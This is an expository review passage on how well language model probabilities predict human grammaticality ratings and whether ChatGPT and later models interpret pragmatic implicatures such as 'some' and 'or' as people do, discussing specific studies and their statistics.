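The correction helped with all the translated sentences and brought the network's performance fairly close to a single person's in German and Russian, but it made the network worse on the linguist's examples. The best score on those examples, 0.51, came from a model that uses only pairs of neighbouring words, with each sentence scored by its most unexpected word. Lau and colleagues point out that such examples are short and often go wrong at one word, which is a reasonable explanation. But the result also means that a model can predict ratings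 moderately well with almost no grammar, since this one can't connect a verb to a subject five words earlier.

Lau and colleagues also concluded that knowledge of grammar may be probabilistic instead of a rule that sorts sentences into two classes, because people's ratings form a continuum and probabilities predict them. They accept that a two-class grammar combined with a theory of processing might explain the same ratings, but nobody had worked out such a theory in enough detail to test. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) examined the logic of this argument, including the choice of graded acceptability as the benchmark. That choice matters for machine-translated text, where general fluency may be enough to match people's ratings.

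### What later models achieved

Newer models' probabilities predict people's ratings better. Lappin reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 from 2020 work on two early transformers, BERT and XLNet. For the open models that Jang and colleagues tested in 2026, average log probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.72 to 0.79. These figures come from different sentences and different kinds of correlation, so they show only a rough trend.

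The judgements models give when prompted have improved faster than those inferred from their probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B's probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.72, while its prompted ratings correlated at 0.88. Hu and Levy found the reverse in 2023 with older models, but they compared sentences in pairs, whereas Jang and colleagues compared unrelated sentences, which is harder to do with probabilities.

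Part of the shortfall comes from the correction. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested SLOR on 1,450 sentences from the 2013 survey of linguists' examples, using two families of open models. They replaced its fixed adjustments with two numbers, β and γ, fitted separately for each model:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{\log p_m(s) - \beta \log p_u(s) + \gamma}{|s|}$$

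SLOR is the special case where β is 1 and γ is 0. The fitted β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR corrects too much for word frequency. β generally fell as the models grew, which Tjuatja and colleagues attribute to larger models' ability to predict rare words from context. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare in English as a whole but not in a chemistry article. The fitted γ was always positive, so SLOR also corrects too much for length.

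For the two largest Pythia models the new formula raised the correlation by 0.17, which works out at an increase from about 0.49 to 0.66. Two random halves of the human participants correlated at 0.86, so a substantial gap remains. The improvement also has a price. Researchers need human ratings to fit β and γ, so the resulting score is no longer a replacement for collecting them. (Tjuatja and colleagues did test each fit on sentences they had left out of it, and two numbers leave little room for overfitting.)

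Removing the whole effect of frequency may be wrong for people as well. Poliak, Chen and Gibson (2025), in *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures*, study questions such as "What did Mary whine that John bought?". If people find such a question odd partly because its wording is improbable, a score without frequency effects will miss part of their judgement.

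### Messages and errors

Nobody can correct for everything that makes a sentence improbable, because much of it is meaning. People rarely have occasion to say that they saw a yak. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues build this into a theory of where sentences come from. A speaker first has a message to express, and then puts it into words either according to the grammar or with an error. The probability of a string of words $s$ is the sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

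$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

$P(m)$ is the probability that someone wants to express message $m$. $P(g \mid m)$ is the probability that they express it grammatically ($g = 1$) or with an error ($g = 0$), and $P(s \mid m, g)$ is the probability that the result is the string $s$. For simplicity, each message has only one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages, although they describe the same event. Errors are rare, and a string with two errors is much less likely than a string with one.

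Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerges" or "emerge". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". On Earth, people are most likely to talk about the one moon, less likely to talk about "a moon", and least likely to talk about several moons.

Suppose that out of every billion messages, people mean to say "The moon emerges" 1,000 times, "A moon emerges" 100 times and "The moons emerge" once. Suppose also that each possible slip (the wrong article, noun form or verb form) happens one time in a hundred. "The moon emerge" then occurs about 10 times per billion, nearly always because someone meant "The moon emerges" and got the verb wrong. "The moons emerge" occurs about 1.1 times, once because someone meant it and 0.1 times because someone meant "The moon emerges" and made two slips.

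| String | Grammatical | Occurrences per billion |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | Yes | 1,001 |
| A moon emerges | Yes | 110 |
| The moons emerge | Yes | 1.1 |
| The moon emerge | No | 10 |
| The moons emerges | No | 10 |
| A moon emerge | No | 1.1 |
| A moons emerges | No | 1.1 |
| A moons emerge | No | 0.02 |

The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" is about nine times as probable as the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, also assigns the ungrammatical string a higher probability. No probability cut-off separates the grammatical strings in the table from the ungrammatical ones, even though the process that produced them follows the grammar except when a slip occurs.

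The table also helps explain a puzzle that Hu and colleagues raise: why the probabilities of good and bad sentences overlap so much when language models almost always write grammatically. The three grammatical strings account for 98% of all occurrences here. A model that wrote sentences with these probabilities would hardly ever make a mistake, but some of its mistakes would still be more probable than some of its correct sentences.

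Comparing two strings with the same message usually gives the right answer. "A moon emerges" is 100 times as probable as "A moon emerge", because the message is the same and only the slip differs. In general, if $\varepsilon$ is the probability of an error and $K$ the number of different errors possible, then for a minimal pair

$$\log P(\text{good}) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(\text{bad}) \approx \log P(m) + \log\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

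The unknown $P(m)$ drops out when we subtract one from the other.

One exception in the table is that "The moons emerges" is more probable than "The moons emerge", although the two differ only in the verb. A person who wrote "The moons emerges" was probably talking about one moon and added an "s" to the noun, so the two strings don't really share a message. Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the test sentences are not close neighbours of sentences with far more probable messages. When a test breaks that assumption, a model with perfect grammar can get a pair wrong.

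### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

The theory leads to three predictions:

1. Across many minimal pairs, the log probabilities of the good and bad sentences should correlate, because each pair shares a message. The correlation should weaken when the two sentences differ more in meaning.
2. The difference in log probability within a pair should correlate with the difference in people's ratings. People's ratings also depend on how plausible the message is, but this cancels out when the message is the same. Again the correlation should weaken as the meanings diverge.
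3. When researchers mix good and bad sentences together and ignore the pairs, probability may separate them poorly.

Hu and colleagues tested these on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, nearly all from existing collections of minimal pairs. The English models were GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama-3-70B (70 billion), and the Chinese models were versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3. They measured how close two sentences were in meaning by using a separate network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists.

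The log probabilities of good and bad sentences correlated strongly in both languages, and the correlation generally fell as their meanings diverged. This is the least surprising result, because two sentences that share all but one or two words will have similar probabilities in almost any model, including one that has learned no grammar. The correlation does rule out the idea that a model's probabilities depend on grammaticality alone.

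The comparison with human ratings is more informative. It used pairs from the 2013 survey and a similar study, along with 213 pairs from a Chinese syntax textbook. Some of the published pairs differ greatly in wording, such as "The apples fell just a short fall to the lower deck ..." and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs with relatively similar wording. In both languages, larger differences in probability went with larger differences in ratings. This relationship was expected to weaken as the paired sentences differed more in meaning. It did so in English but not clearly in Chinese, perhaps because the Chinese pairs varied less in how far apart their meanings were or because the network that measured meaning was worse at Chinese.

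For the mixed sentences, which were all English, they calculated how often a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. No model scored above 0.75 with any of five scoring methods, including SLOR, although the same models chose correctly in about 80% of pairs. The prediction was only that separation might be poor, so almost any result would have been compatible with it. Still, the theory explains the result well. A good sentence scores higher than an unrelated bad one unless the bad one's message is more than $K/\varepsilon$ times as probable. In the moon example this factor is 100, and the messages people express in real life differ in probability by far more than that.

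### The argument for a threshold

The strongest opposition comes from the researchers who reported ChatGPT's near-chance accuracy on single sentences. In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) argue that people can judge a sentence without a comparison because grammaticality is a property of the sentence itself. In their view, a sentence either breaks a rule of the grammar or doesn't, and can't break one "just a bit". They therefore expect that if a model's probabilities contain knowledge of grammar, some cut-off will separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

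They looked for a probability cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using both the 80 sentences from their own experiment and BLiMP. Even the best possible cut-off for each model classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly, about the same as for the two davinci models. For the davinci models, they also tried the average probability per word and the probability of the least expected word, but both did slightly worse than the probability of the whole sentence.

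Leivada and colleagues anticipate the reply that sentence pairs are necessary to control for word frequency and meaning. They think this reply weakens the case for using probability, since it amounts to admitting that probability measures how often a sentence is likely to occur and has no particular connection with grammar. In their view, a model that needs a comparison sentence is already unlike a person. They also suggest that models may assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences because such sentences are more common in the training text, without having learned any general rule. They object to comparing models' probabilities with people's judgements because nobody can measure the probabilities in a person's head.

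The message-and-error theory answers part of this with the moon example, where the grammar is built in and still no cut-off works. The failure of every cut-off therefore does not show that a model lacks grammar. The argument about infinitely many sentences leads to the same conclusion for raw probability. On fairness, Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit what it tests. We shouldn't judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube, and language models are trained to predict text, not to classify sentences.

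But the theory sharpens the contrast with people. Human ratings also depend partly on plausibility, yet a single cut-off on those ratings worked well in the 2013 survey. When people judge a sentence's wording, they evidently discount most of what makes its message improbable. Those factors still lower the probability a model assigns, and SLOR corrects only for length and word frequency. So whatever the model has learned, a sentence's probability is a poor substitute for a judgement of that sentence, though the difference in probability between two well-matched sentences is a much better substitute for a preference between them.

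A matched pair controls for how common the message is but not for how common a particular phrase is, so it doesn't rule out that models merely reproduce what is common. A model may assign a higher probability to "The moon emerges" than to "The moon emerge" because it has learned agreement or because "moon" often comes before verbs ending in "s" in its training data. Researchers can make the second explanation less likely by using new or implausible sentences. One of the English collections that Hu and colleagues used includes 67,000 deliberately implausible pairs.

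### Whether the distinction belongs to the model

Roni Katzir made a deeper objection in a 2023 reply to Piantadosi, arguing that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. A person can find a sentence such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" improbable but perfectly grammatical. A language model outputs a single number for the sentence, its probability, with no separate judgement of grammaticality. Hu and colleagues note, however, that Katzir and Danny Fox later accepted that probability can sometimes match grammaticality closely enough to be informative.

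The theory shows that a sentence's probability can contain information about both how likely its message is and whether it is grammatical, and how to isolate the grammatical part. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" has a very improbable message, but the reversed version expresses that message only through several errors, if at all, so it should be even less probable. This answers the claim that probability contains no information about grammaticality.

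The equation describes how text is produced, but it doesn't show that a model itself separates $m$ from $g$. A network could learn to match the resulting probabilities without having anything inside it that corresponds to either. In a minimal-pair test, the researcher separates the two by choosing sentences with the same message. To find out whether the model also separates them, researchers have to examine its internal activations.

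### Knowing what not to say

Some of the best evidence for comparing probabilities concerns verbs that unexpectedly sound wrong in a construction. English speakers say "She gave the library the books" but not "She donated the library the books", though nobody teaches them this. One explanation, statistical preemption, is that learners keep hearing "donated the books to the library" where "donated the library the books" would have worked just as well, and conclude that people don't say it the second way. A rival explanation, entrenchment, is that hearing a verb often in any construction makes new uses of it sound wrong.

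Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested 14 open models on 80 verbs of this kind, with five sentence frames for each verb. They measured how much higher the average surprisal per word (the negative logarithm of its probability) was in the unusual construction than in the usual one. For LLaMA-2 7B, the difference was 2.41 bits for verbs that strongly prefer one construction, 1.12 for verbs with a weaker preference and 0.33 for verbs that allow both freely. A difference of 2.41 bits means each word is, on average, about one-fifth as probable in the unusual construction.

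The study compared these differences, verb by verb, with 50,000 choices that 500 people had already made between the two constructions. The correlation was 0.79 for LLaMA-2 7B. It ranged from 0.52 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.83 for LLaMA-2 70B, and rose steadily with size within the Pythia family. The study also reports a correlation of 0.74 over 24 verbs that resist a causative use, such as "swim", but its own list contains only 20 such verbs.

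Guo and colleagues then compared 20 verbs that have one dominant competing construction with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. The average difference in surprisal for LLaMA-2 7B was 2.36 bits for the first group and 0.91 bits for the second, which favours preemption over entrenchment. An analysis of the human data that used no model gave a similar result. The dominance of the competing construction in text correlated with people's choices at 0.58 when the verb's overall frequency was held constant. Overall frequency correlated with their choices at only 0.12 when that dominance was held constant, which was not significant.

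Guo and colleagues also changed the frequencies directly, by training GPT-2 further on made-up sentences with ten of the verbs. Tripling the usual construction increased the difference in surprisal by 0.73 bits, while tripling the unusual one reduced it by only 0.29 bits. They see this asymmetry as a sign of preemption, but acknowledge that it could have come from the original training text, which already favoured the usual construction. Neither explanation easily accounts for why making the two constructions equally frequent reduced the difference by 0.43 bits, more than tripling the unusual one did.

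The correlations are impressive because they concern how strongly one sentence is preferred, not just which one. But they come from the conditions that suit probabilities best, since the two sentences describe the same event in nearly the same words and the participants were also choosing between two wordings. The study therefore supports using probability to compare sentences, but it provides no evidence on whether probability can replace a rating of a single sentence.

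It also complicates Chomsky's contrast between likely and grammatical. If preemption is right, "She donated the library the books" sounds bad because speakers so consistently say something else. For verbs like this, the objection that a model only tracks what is common is much weaker, since people may have learned the restriction in the same way. Chomsky's sentence about green ideas is different, because no familiar alternative wording explains why the reversed string is worse. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the models learn from competition between particular wordings or form more abstract classes of verbs.

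### Models that do not reveal their probabilities

Many commercial chat models don't provide their probabilities, so researchers can't use these methods on them. Leivada and colleagues suspect that OpenAI stopped providing probabilities because they reveal too much about its training data.

Results from open models do not necessarily carry over to a chatbot. The experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues used only base models, which have not gone through post-training. Guo and colleagues chose base models because training a model to follow instructions can change its probabilities in ways that are hard to interpret. ChatGPT has had that training, so even if OpenAI published its probabilities, researchers would have to check again how well they match people's judgements.

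## Did ChatGPT draw the same implicatures as people?

Qiu, Duan and Cai (2023), in *Pragmatic Implicature Processing in ChatGPT*, repeated three earlier experiments on implicature with the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which they also tested on grammaticality. In each original experiment, people had drawn an implicature more often in one condition than in another. Since implicature has no answer key, they mainly tested whether ChatGPT's answers would shift in the same way. They concluded that ChatGPT's answers did not shift that way in any of the three experiments.

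The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning they publicly filed their plans before collecting any answers. They recruited no human participants and took the human results from the original publications.

### Told to judge literally

The first experiment came from a 2012 study by Ryan Doran and colleagues at Northwestern University. Participants read a short exchange between Irene and Sam, followed by a fact. In one item, Irene asks how much cake Gus ate at his sister's birthday party, and Sam answers, "He ate most of the cake." The fact is that Gus ate the entire cake by himself. Sam's answer is literally true but underinformative, because "all" would have told Irene more. A participant who answers "false" therefore counts as having drawn the implicature.

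The 44 test items covered all three of Levinson's types of implicature. For example, people normally take "She walked into the bathroom. The window was open" to mean that the window was in the bathroom, although it could be somewhere else.

Some participants judged whether Sam's answer was true, and others judged whether it was literally true. People answered "false" 50% of the time when asked if it was true and 44% when asked if it was literally true, a small but significant difference. ChatGPT answered "false" in 81% and 78% of sessions, with 200 sessions per condition, and the difference was not reliable.

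Qiu and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT could not suppress implicatures even when told to. But the instruction had only a small effect on people too. On the log-odds scale that the statistical analysis used, the human drop from 50% to 44% is

$$\ln\frac{0.44}{0.56} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx -0.24$$

and the same calculation gives −0.18 for ChatGPT's drop from 81% to 78%. The analysis itself, which also allowed for differences between items, put ChatGPT's drop at −0.15, with a credible interval (the range in which the true value probably lies) from −0.9 to 0.63. The human figure is well inside that range. So the experiment can't distinguish ChatGPT's reaction to the word "literally" from people's, even though only the human result was significant.

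The clearer difference is in the overall rejection rate, with ChatGPT rejecting about four in five of Sam's answers and people about half. Some of this gap could come from ChatGPT's general tendency to answer "false", which would raise its rate in both conditions even if it drew no implicatures.

People's ability to separate the two kinds of meaning also depended on the kind of phrase. ScienceBlog's *New way to distinguish between literal meaning and contextual meaning*, a news report on the 2012 study, notes that existing classifications of implicature did not predict these differences. ChatGPT showed no reliable difference between Levinson's three types, but this doesn't clearly distinguish it from people, because averages over such broad types could easily hide differences between, say, numerals and quantifiers.

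Doran and colleagues had a third condition, in which participants answered from the point of view of "Literal Lucy", a character who takes everything literally. People accepted more of the underinformative answers in this condition than with the plain instruction. Qiu and colleagues planned to include Lucy but first checked whether ChatGPT could handle the condition. It consistently failed the check, so, as preregistered, they collected no data for that condition. The failure is probably better evidence of a difference from people than the comparison of 81% with 78%, because adopting Lucy's point of view helped people most. But it doesn't show whether ChatGPT had trouble with literal meaning or with playing the part.

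### A crab or a starfish

The second experiment tested whether the question under discussion affects the interpretation of "or". Zondervan (2010), in *Scalar Implicatures or Focus*, used stories such as one in which Julie and Karin look for marine animals on a beach. Julie finds a crab and then a starfish, and Karin finds nothing. In one version, Karin's mother asks what kind of marine animals Julie has found. In the other, she asks who has found a crab or a starfish. In both versions, Karin answers that Julie found a crab or a starfish, and the reader decides whether that is true.

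The focus of an answer is the part that gives the requested information, and the rest is background. When the mother asks what Julie found, the focus is "a crab or a starfish", and it matters whether Julie found one animal or both. When the mother asks who found a crab or a starfish, the focus is "Julie", and the number of animals hardly matters. Some theories of implicature therefore predict that listeners will take "or" to mean "not both" more often when it is in focus.

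Zondervan gave 46 students at Utrecht University six such stories, three with each type of question, and 14 fillers, all in Dutch. The students called the answer false 67% of the time when "or" was in focus and 41% of the time when it was in the background. Half of the students called more answers false when "or" was in focus, and only three showed the opposite pattern.

The effect of focus may be larger than these averages show, because once people had rejected one "or" answer, they seemed to keep rejecting others to be consistent. On the first test story each person read, the rates were 61% and 26%.

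Zondervan also checked whether the 41% came from guessing. If all 46 students had tossed a coin for each of their three background stories, about six would have rejected all three answers and about six would have rejected none. The actual numbers were 11 and 18. So the 41% came partly from students who were each consistent in how they interpreted "or" but differed from one another.

Qiu and colleagues used English versions of the stories, with 14 new fillers, in 200 sessions. ChatGPT called the "or" answers false in only 3 of 1,200 trials, once when "or" was in focus and twice when it was in the background. It was not answering "true" to everything, since it correctly rejected 1,394 of 1,400 false fillers. It accepted 1,304 of 1,400 true fillers, so it rejected plainly true statements more often (about 7%) than the answers with "or" (0.25%).

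Consistency with earlier answers doesn't explain this result. Each session included all six "or" stories, mixed in with the fillers, so ChatGPT's first answer about "or" could have influenced the later ones. But it rejected only three "or" answers in total, so it must have accepted the first one in at least 197 of the 200 sessions.

A more serious doubt is whether a true-or-false question measures implicature at all. Zondervan argued that it probably doesn't measure it very well. In ordinary conversation, a listener uses the speaker's words to work out what happened. A reader of this story already knows that Julie found both animals, so has nothing to work out. The reader may reject Karin's answer only because "and" would have described the events better.

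Conversely, a reader might take "or" to mean "not both" but still accept Karin's answer because she correctly named Julie as the one who found something. ChatGPT's 1,197 "true" answers therefore show how it compared a sentence with known facts, not what it would have inferred about the animals if Karin's answer had been its only information.

Zondervan also warned against relying on absolute rates, citing work by Gennaro Chierchia and colleagues. They found that 59% of responses to "If Jeremy is a child or foreign, he must fill out a form" reflected the enriched reading. Theorists expect almost none, since a foreign child would presumably have to fill out the form too. For the plain statement "Jeremy is a child or foreign", the figure was 67%. The difference between two conditions is a better guide than either rate alone, but ChatGPT's rates were so close to zero that they left almost no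 room for a difference.

### "Some people hated your poem"

Qiu and colleagues' third experiment was about "some" and politeness. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, asked 53 students in Toulouse to imagine joining a poetry club with five other members. The others have discussed the student's poem in private, and one of them confides either that "Some people loved your poem" or that "Some people hated your poem". The student is then asked whether it is possible that everyone loved it, or that everyone hated it. A second story replaced the poem with a recipe in a cooking club. Each student read one story with good news and the other with bad news.

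Answering "no" means taking "some" to mean "not all". Of the 53 students, 83% answered "no" after good news, but only 58% did after bad news. Thirty answered "no" both times, eight answered "yes" both times, 14 answered "no" only after the good news, and one only after the bad news.

Bonnefon and colleagues explained the difference using the idea of face, a person's public self-esteem. "Some people hated your poem" threatens the listener's face, so a kind speaker who knows that everyone hated it may say "some" to spare the listener's feelings. A listener who realises this has less reason to conclude that anyone liked the poem.

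Another possible explanation is that hearing that some people hated a poem may be enough to make its author put it away, so it no longer matters whether everyone did. To test this, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 120 students at Durham how likely a speaker would be to say "some" if all six people had hated, or loved, a group trip or a bowl of chili. When the listener was responsible for the trip or chili, the average on a 10-point scale was 5.6 for "hated" and 4.1 for "loved". When someone else was responsible, the averages were 4.3 and 3.9, not a significant difference. Bad news would discourage the listener from recommending a stranger's chili just as much as from cooking their own again, so the politeness explanation fits the results better.

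In a final experiment, 50 students rated how precise and how kind the speaker was. When all six people had hated something, the students rated "some people hated" as imprecise, but kinder than when only three had hated it (7.3 against 5.7 out of 10). The students evidently understood that a speaker may say less than she knows out of kindness.

Qiu and colleagues ran the poem and recipe stories in 200 sessions and discarded two because ChatGPT got a practice question wrong. It answered "no" to all 396 remaining test questions, so it took "some" to rule out "all" whether the news was good or bad.

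The question measures belief as well as interpretation. A listener can understand a friend to mean "not everyone hated it" and still suspect that everyone did. Mazzarella and colleagues draw this distinction in later work on the same kind of stories, and argue that earlier research neglected it. ChatGPT may therefore have understood "some" much as people did but, unlike them, never doubted the speaker's word.

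### Two fixed answers

The table shows how often people and ChatGPT gave the answer that counts as an implicature, in per cent.

| Experiment | Condition | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's answers | Is it true? | 50 | 81 |
| Sam's answers | Is it literally true? | 44 | 78 |
| "Or" | In focus | 67 | 0.2 |
| "Or" | In the background | 41 | 0.3 |
| "Some" | Good news | 83 | 100 |
| "Some" | Bad news | 58 | 100 |

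In the last two experiments, ChatGPT always gave "some" the enriched reading and almost never gave it to "or". It chose that reading more often than people did for "some" and less often for "or", so it had no general preference for literal or enriched readings.

Yet these answers would be normal for a single person. More than half of the students in Toulouse answered "no" to both questions, as ChatGPT did, and Zondervan found that 12 of 46 students did not enrich "or" in either condition. But ChatGPT's answers did not vary across 200 sessions, as they would have across 200 people.

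### Two explanations and the trouble with "or"

Qiu and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that people and ChatGPT learn words like "some" differently. They cite evidence that children learn the literal meaning first and the implicature later, which leaves adults with both readings. ChatGPT learned from text in which people mostly use such words with their implicatures, so it should favour the reading with the implicature more than people do. This fits ChatGPT's answers about "some" and its high rate of "false" answers in the first experiment, but it predicts the wrong result for "or", which ChatGPT nearly always took literally. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why.

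The explanation also does not fit the results for "some" well. If the training text reflects how people communicate, it should include cases where someone says "some" out of tact, and replies from people who recognised the tact. Bonnefon and colleagues mention an analysis of taped American conversations in which speakers used words such as "possibly" to protect someone's face about four times in ten. Written text may contain fewer examples, but there should still be plenty. Training on a large amount of ordinary language is therefore a reason to expect sensitivity to context, so it does not explain a lack of it.

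Even the claim about children is less certain than it sounds. Katsos (2017) contrasts two sets of experiments. In Ira Noveck's, children of 8 and 10 accepted underinformative sentences. In Anna Papafragou and Julien Musolino's, five-year-olds did well with some implicatures and improved a lot after practice at noticing odd descriptions, in which the experimenter would ask, for example, whether "a little animal with brown ears" could be said better. Young children may therefore be able to draw implicatures before they realise that an experimenter wants them to reject a sentence for being underinformative.

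The learning explanation might still hold if ChatGPT saw more literal uses of "or" than of "some". It may have, because people often use "or" in rules, conditions and questions, where it usually allows both options. Zondervan also came to doubt that the "not both" reading of "or" is a scalar implicature, which would be another reason to expect the two words to behave differently. But neither point explains why ChatGPT's rejection rate was close to zero in stories where people rejected the answer up to two-thirds of the time. To test this explanation, someone would have to count how often each reading occurs in similar contexts in text like ChatGPT's training data.

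The second explanation is that human minds have limited resources, so people may enrich a literal meaning only when the context makes the effort worthwhile. A computer doesn't need to save effort in this way and could enrich the meaning every time. There is some evidence for the claim about people. Bonnefon and colleagues cite experiments in which adults took longer to interpret "some" as "some but not all" than to interpret it literally. They also reached the enriched meaning less often when they had to answer quickly or do something else at the same time.

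But if effort didn't limit ChatGPT, it should have enriched "or" as well. In 1,197 of 1,200 trials, it instead gave the reading that supposedly takes less effort.

Saving effort is also a poor explanation for how people interpreted the hurtful statements, because avoiding the work of enrichment should have made them answer faster. *Processing scalar inferences in face-threatening contexts* tested this by measuring response times and giving people a distracting second task. Statements such as "some people hated your speech" made people more willing to accept that everyone hated it, but this interpretation took longer and was harder than usual. Mazzarella and colleagues dispute part of this result, arguing that people slow down when they decide how to answer the question, not when they understand the sentence. Either way, people seem to think more about the hurtful statement, presumably because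 they consider why the speaker chose those words. ChatGPT's uniform answers could mean that it left out that consideration, rather than that it had effort to spare.

### Borrowed participants and one-word answers

The tests of "some" and "or" differed in the task as well as the word. The beach story included the fact that Julie had found both animals, and ChatGPT judged whether a sentence was true. The poem story left out how many people hated the poem, and ChatGPT judged what was possible. By Zondervan's argument, the second task is closer to how implicatures work in conversation, so some of the contrast between the two words may come from the difference in task.

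The question can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also judged truth against known facts in the first experiment and still rejected about 80% of Sam's answers. A researcher could separate the effects of the question and the word by using both questions with both words. For instance, they could tell ChatGPT only that Julie found a crab or a starfish and ask whether she might have found both.

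The human figures are also an imperfect match. Zondervan's participants read Dutch, and the students in Toulouse presumably read French, while ChatGPT read English. The politeness effect also appeared among the English speakers in Durham, though on a different scale. Zondervan told participants to follow their intuition because there were no right or wrong answers, whereas ChatGPT began with two practice questions that each had a correct answer, which could have encouraged it to treat the stories as a logic test. These differences make it risky to interpret a gap of ten points between ChatGPT and people, but it is hard to see how they could explain the gap between 67% and 0.2%.

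The last two experiments also used very few stories, with six pairs for "or" and just two stories for "some". Running them in 200 sessions doesn't make up for that. The conclusion that ChatGPT ignores politeness in general is based only on the two "some" stories, one about a poem and the other about a recipe.

Qiu and colleagues also required one-word answers. This is fair in one sense, because people had to choose between two options as well, but it hides how strongly a model favours its answer. Suppose the probability of "yes" was 0.01% after "Some people loved your poem" and 0.5% after "Some people hated your poem". "Yes" would then be about fifty times as likely after the bad news, as politeness predicts, but there would be a 37% chance of seeing no "yes" in 198 sessions (0.995¹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.37). The experiment therefore shows that any effect of context was too small to change ChatGPT's answers,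 but it doesn't rule out an effect on the model.

The negative result is convincing for researchers who want to use ChatGPT in place of participants, since they need only its answers to match people's. A researcher who relied on this version would have concluded from the beach stories that English speakers hardly ever take "or" to mean "not both", and from the poem that tact makes no difference to what people believe. The broader claim that language models do not compute implicatures as people do has much less support, because all the evidence comes from one early version of one chatbot. *How does GPT-4.1 comprehend conversational implicatures* reports that a later OpenAI model recovered implicatures of all three of Levinson's types. But that study used nine open-ended questions, so it can't show how often the model draws an implicature or whether the rate changes with context as people's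 does.

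## How do later models compare with people on implicature?

The February 2023 version of ChatGPT always enriched "some" in the poem and recipe stories and almost never enriched "or" in the beach stories, regardless of context. Whether language models in general share this weakness depends partly on what counts as interpreting implicatures as people do, for which researchers have used at least three standards.

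A model can match people on implicature in three ways. First, it can choose the intended meaning, which for "some" is normally "not all". Second, it can enrich as often as people do. Most but not all of the students in Toulouse enriched "Some people loved your poem", so a model that does this in every session chooses the intended meaning but has the wrong rate. Third, its rate can shift with the context and the word as people's does. The students enriched less often after bad news, but ChatGPT didn't. A model could show this drop even if it enriched too often overall. Most later studies test only whether models choose the intended meaning, and models have clearly improved at that.

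### Choosing the intended meaning

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to her party on Friday, and he answers, "I have to work". The researchers added either "which means no" or "which means yes" and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. They could not see these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they asked those models to answer yes or no. People gave the expected answer 86.2% of the time. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent, with zero and five worked examples in the prompt.

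| Model | Further training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere base model | None | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| BlenderBot | Conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| Flan-T5 | One instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Cohere command model | A new instruction for each example | 60.2 | 75.4 |
| ChatGPT | A new instruction for each example | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4 | A new instruction for each example | 81.8 | 82.0 |

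Ruis and colleagues concluded that the kind of further training mattered a great deal. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its models, so the clearest evidence comes from two Cohere models. Cohere made the command model by training the base model on varied instructions, and with five examples it was ten points more accurate than the base model. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the expected form of the answer, since the command model did just as well when the researchers gave the examples random answers.

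*PUB* (2024), a collection of tests of pragmatic understanding, qualifies this conclusion. It found that training on instructions helped small models but made less difference as models grew, until base and instruction-trained models did about equally well. The disagreement matters less now because the chatbots people use have all had some of this training.

Both people and models did worse on replies whose meaning depended on context. For example, "I've gotta get up early", in answer to "Want to stay for a nightcap?", means no only because staying out late makes it harder to get up early. By contrast, "Some", in answer to "You know all these people?", means no in almost any context. GPT-4's performance gap between the two kinds of reply remained large however many examples it was given.

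By late 2023, GPT-4 could interpret implicature in longer conversations. Yue, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, took 200 dialogues from the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman* and wrote four interpretations of one line in each. In one dialogue, a woman called Wei lets slip that she sneaked out of her parents' house, then claims she meant "skated", since the same Chinese character can mean both. The correct interpretation is that she is covering up her mistake. GPT-4 chose the intended meaning 94% of the time, compared with 93.1% for people and 55% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT. Results from one chatbot therefore did not reliably apply to others, even in the same year.

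The human figure comes from only ten students, who answered 32 of the questions. GPT-4's training data may also have included the scripts or viewers' explanations of the jokes. But the GPT-3.5 models were probably trained on much of the same text and did far worse, so exposure alone seems unlikely to explain GPT-4's score.

Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, gave 36 new items to 20 people and two small commercial models. People chose the intended interpretation 92.1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 86.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 80.6%. The differences were not statistically significant, but a six-point gap is only about two of the 36 items, so the study can't show that the models are as good as people.

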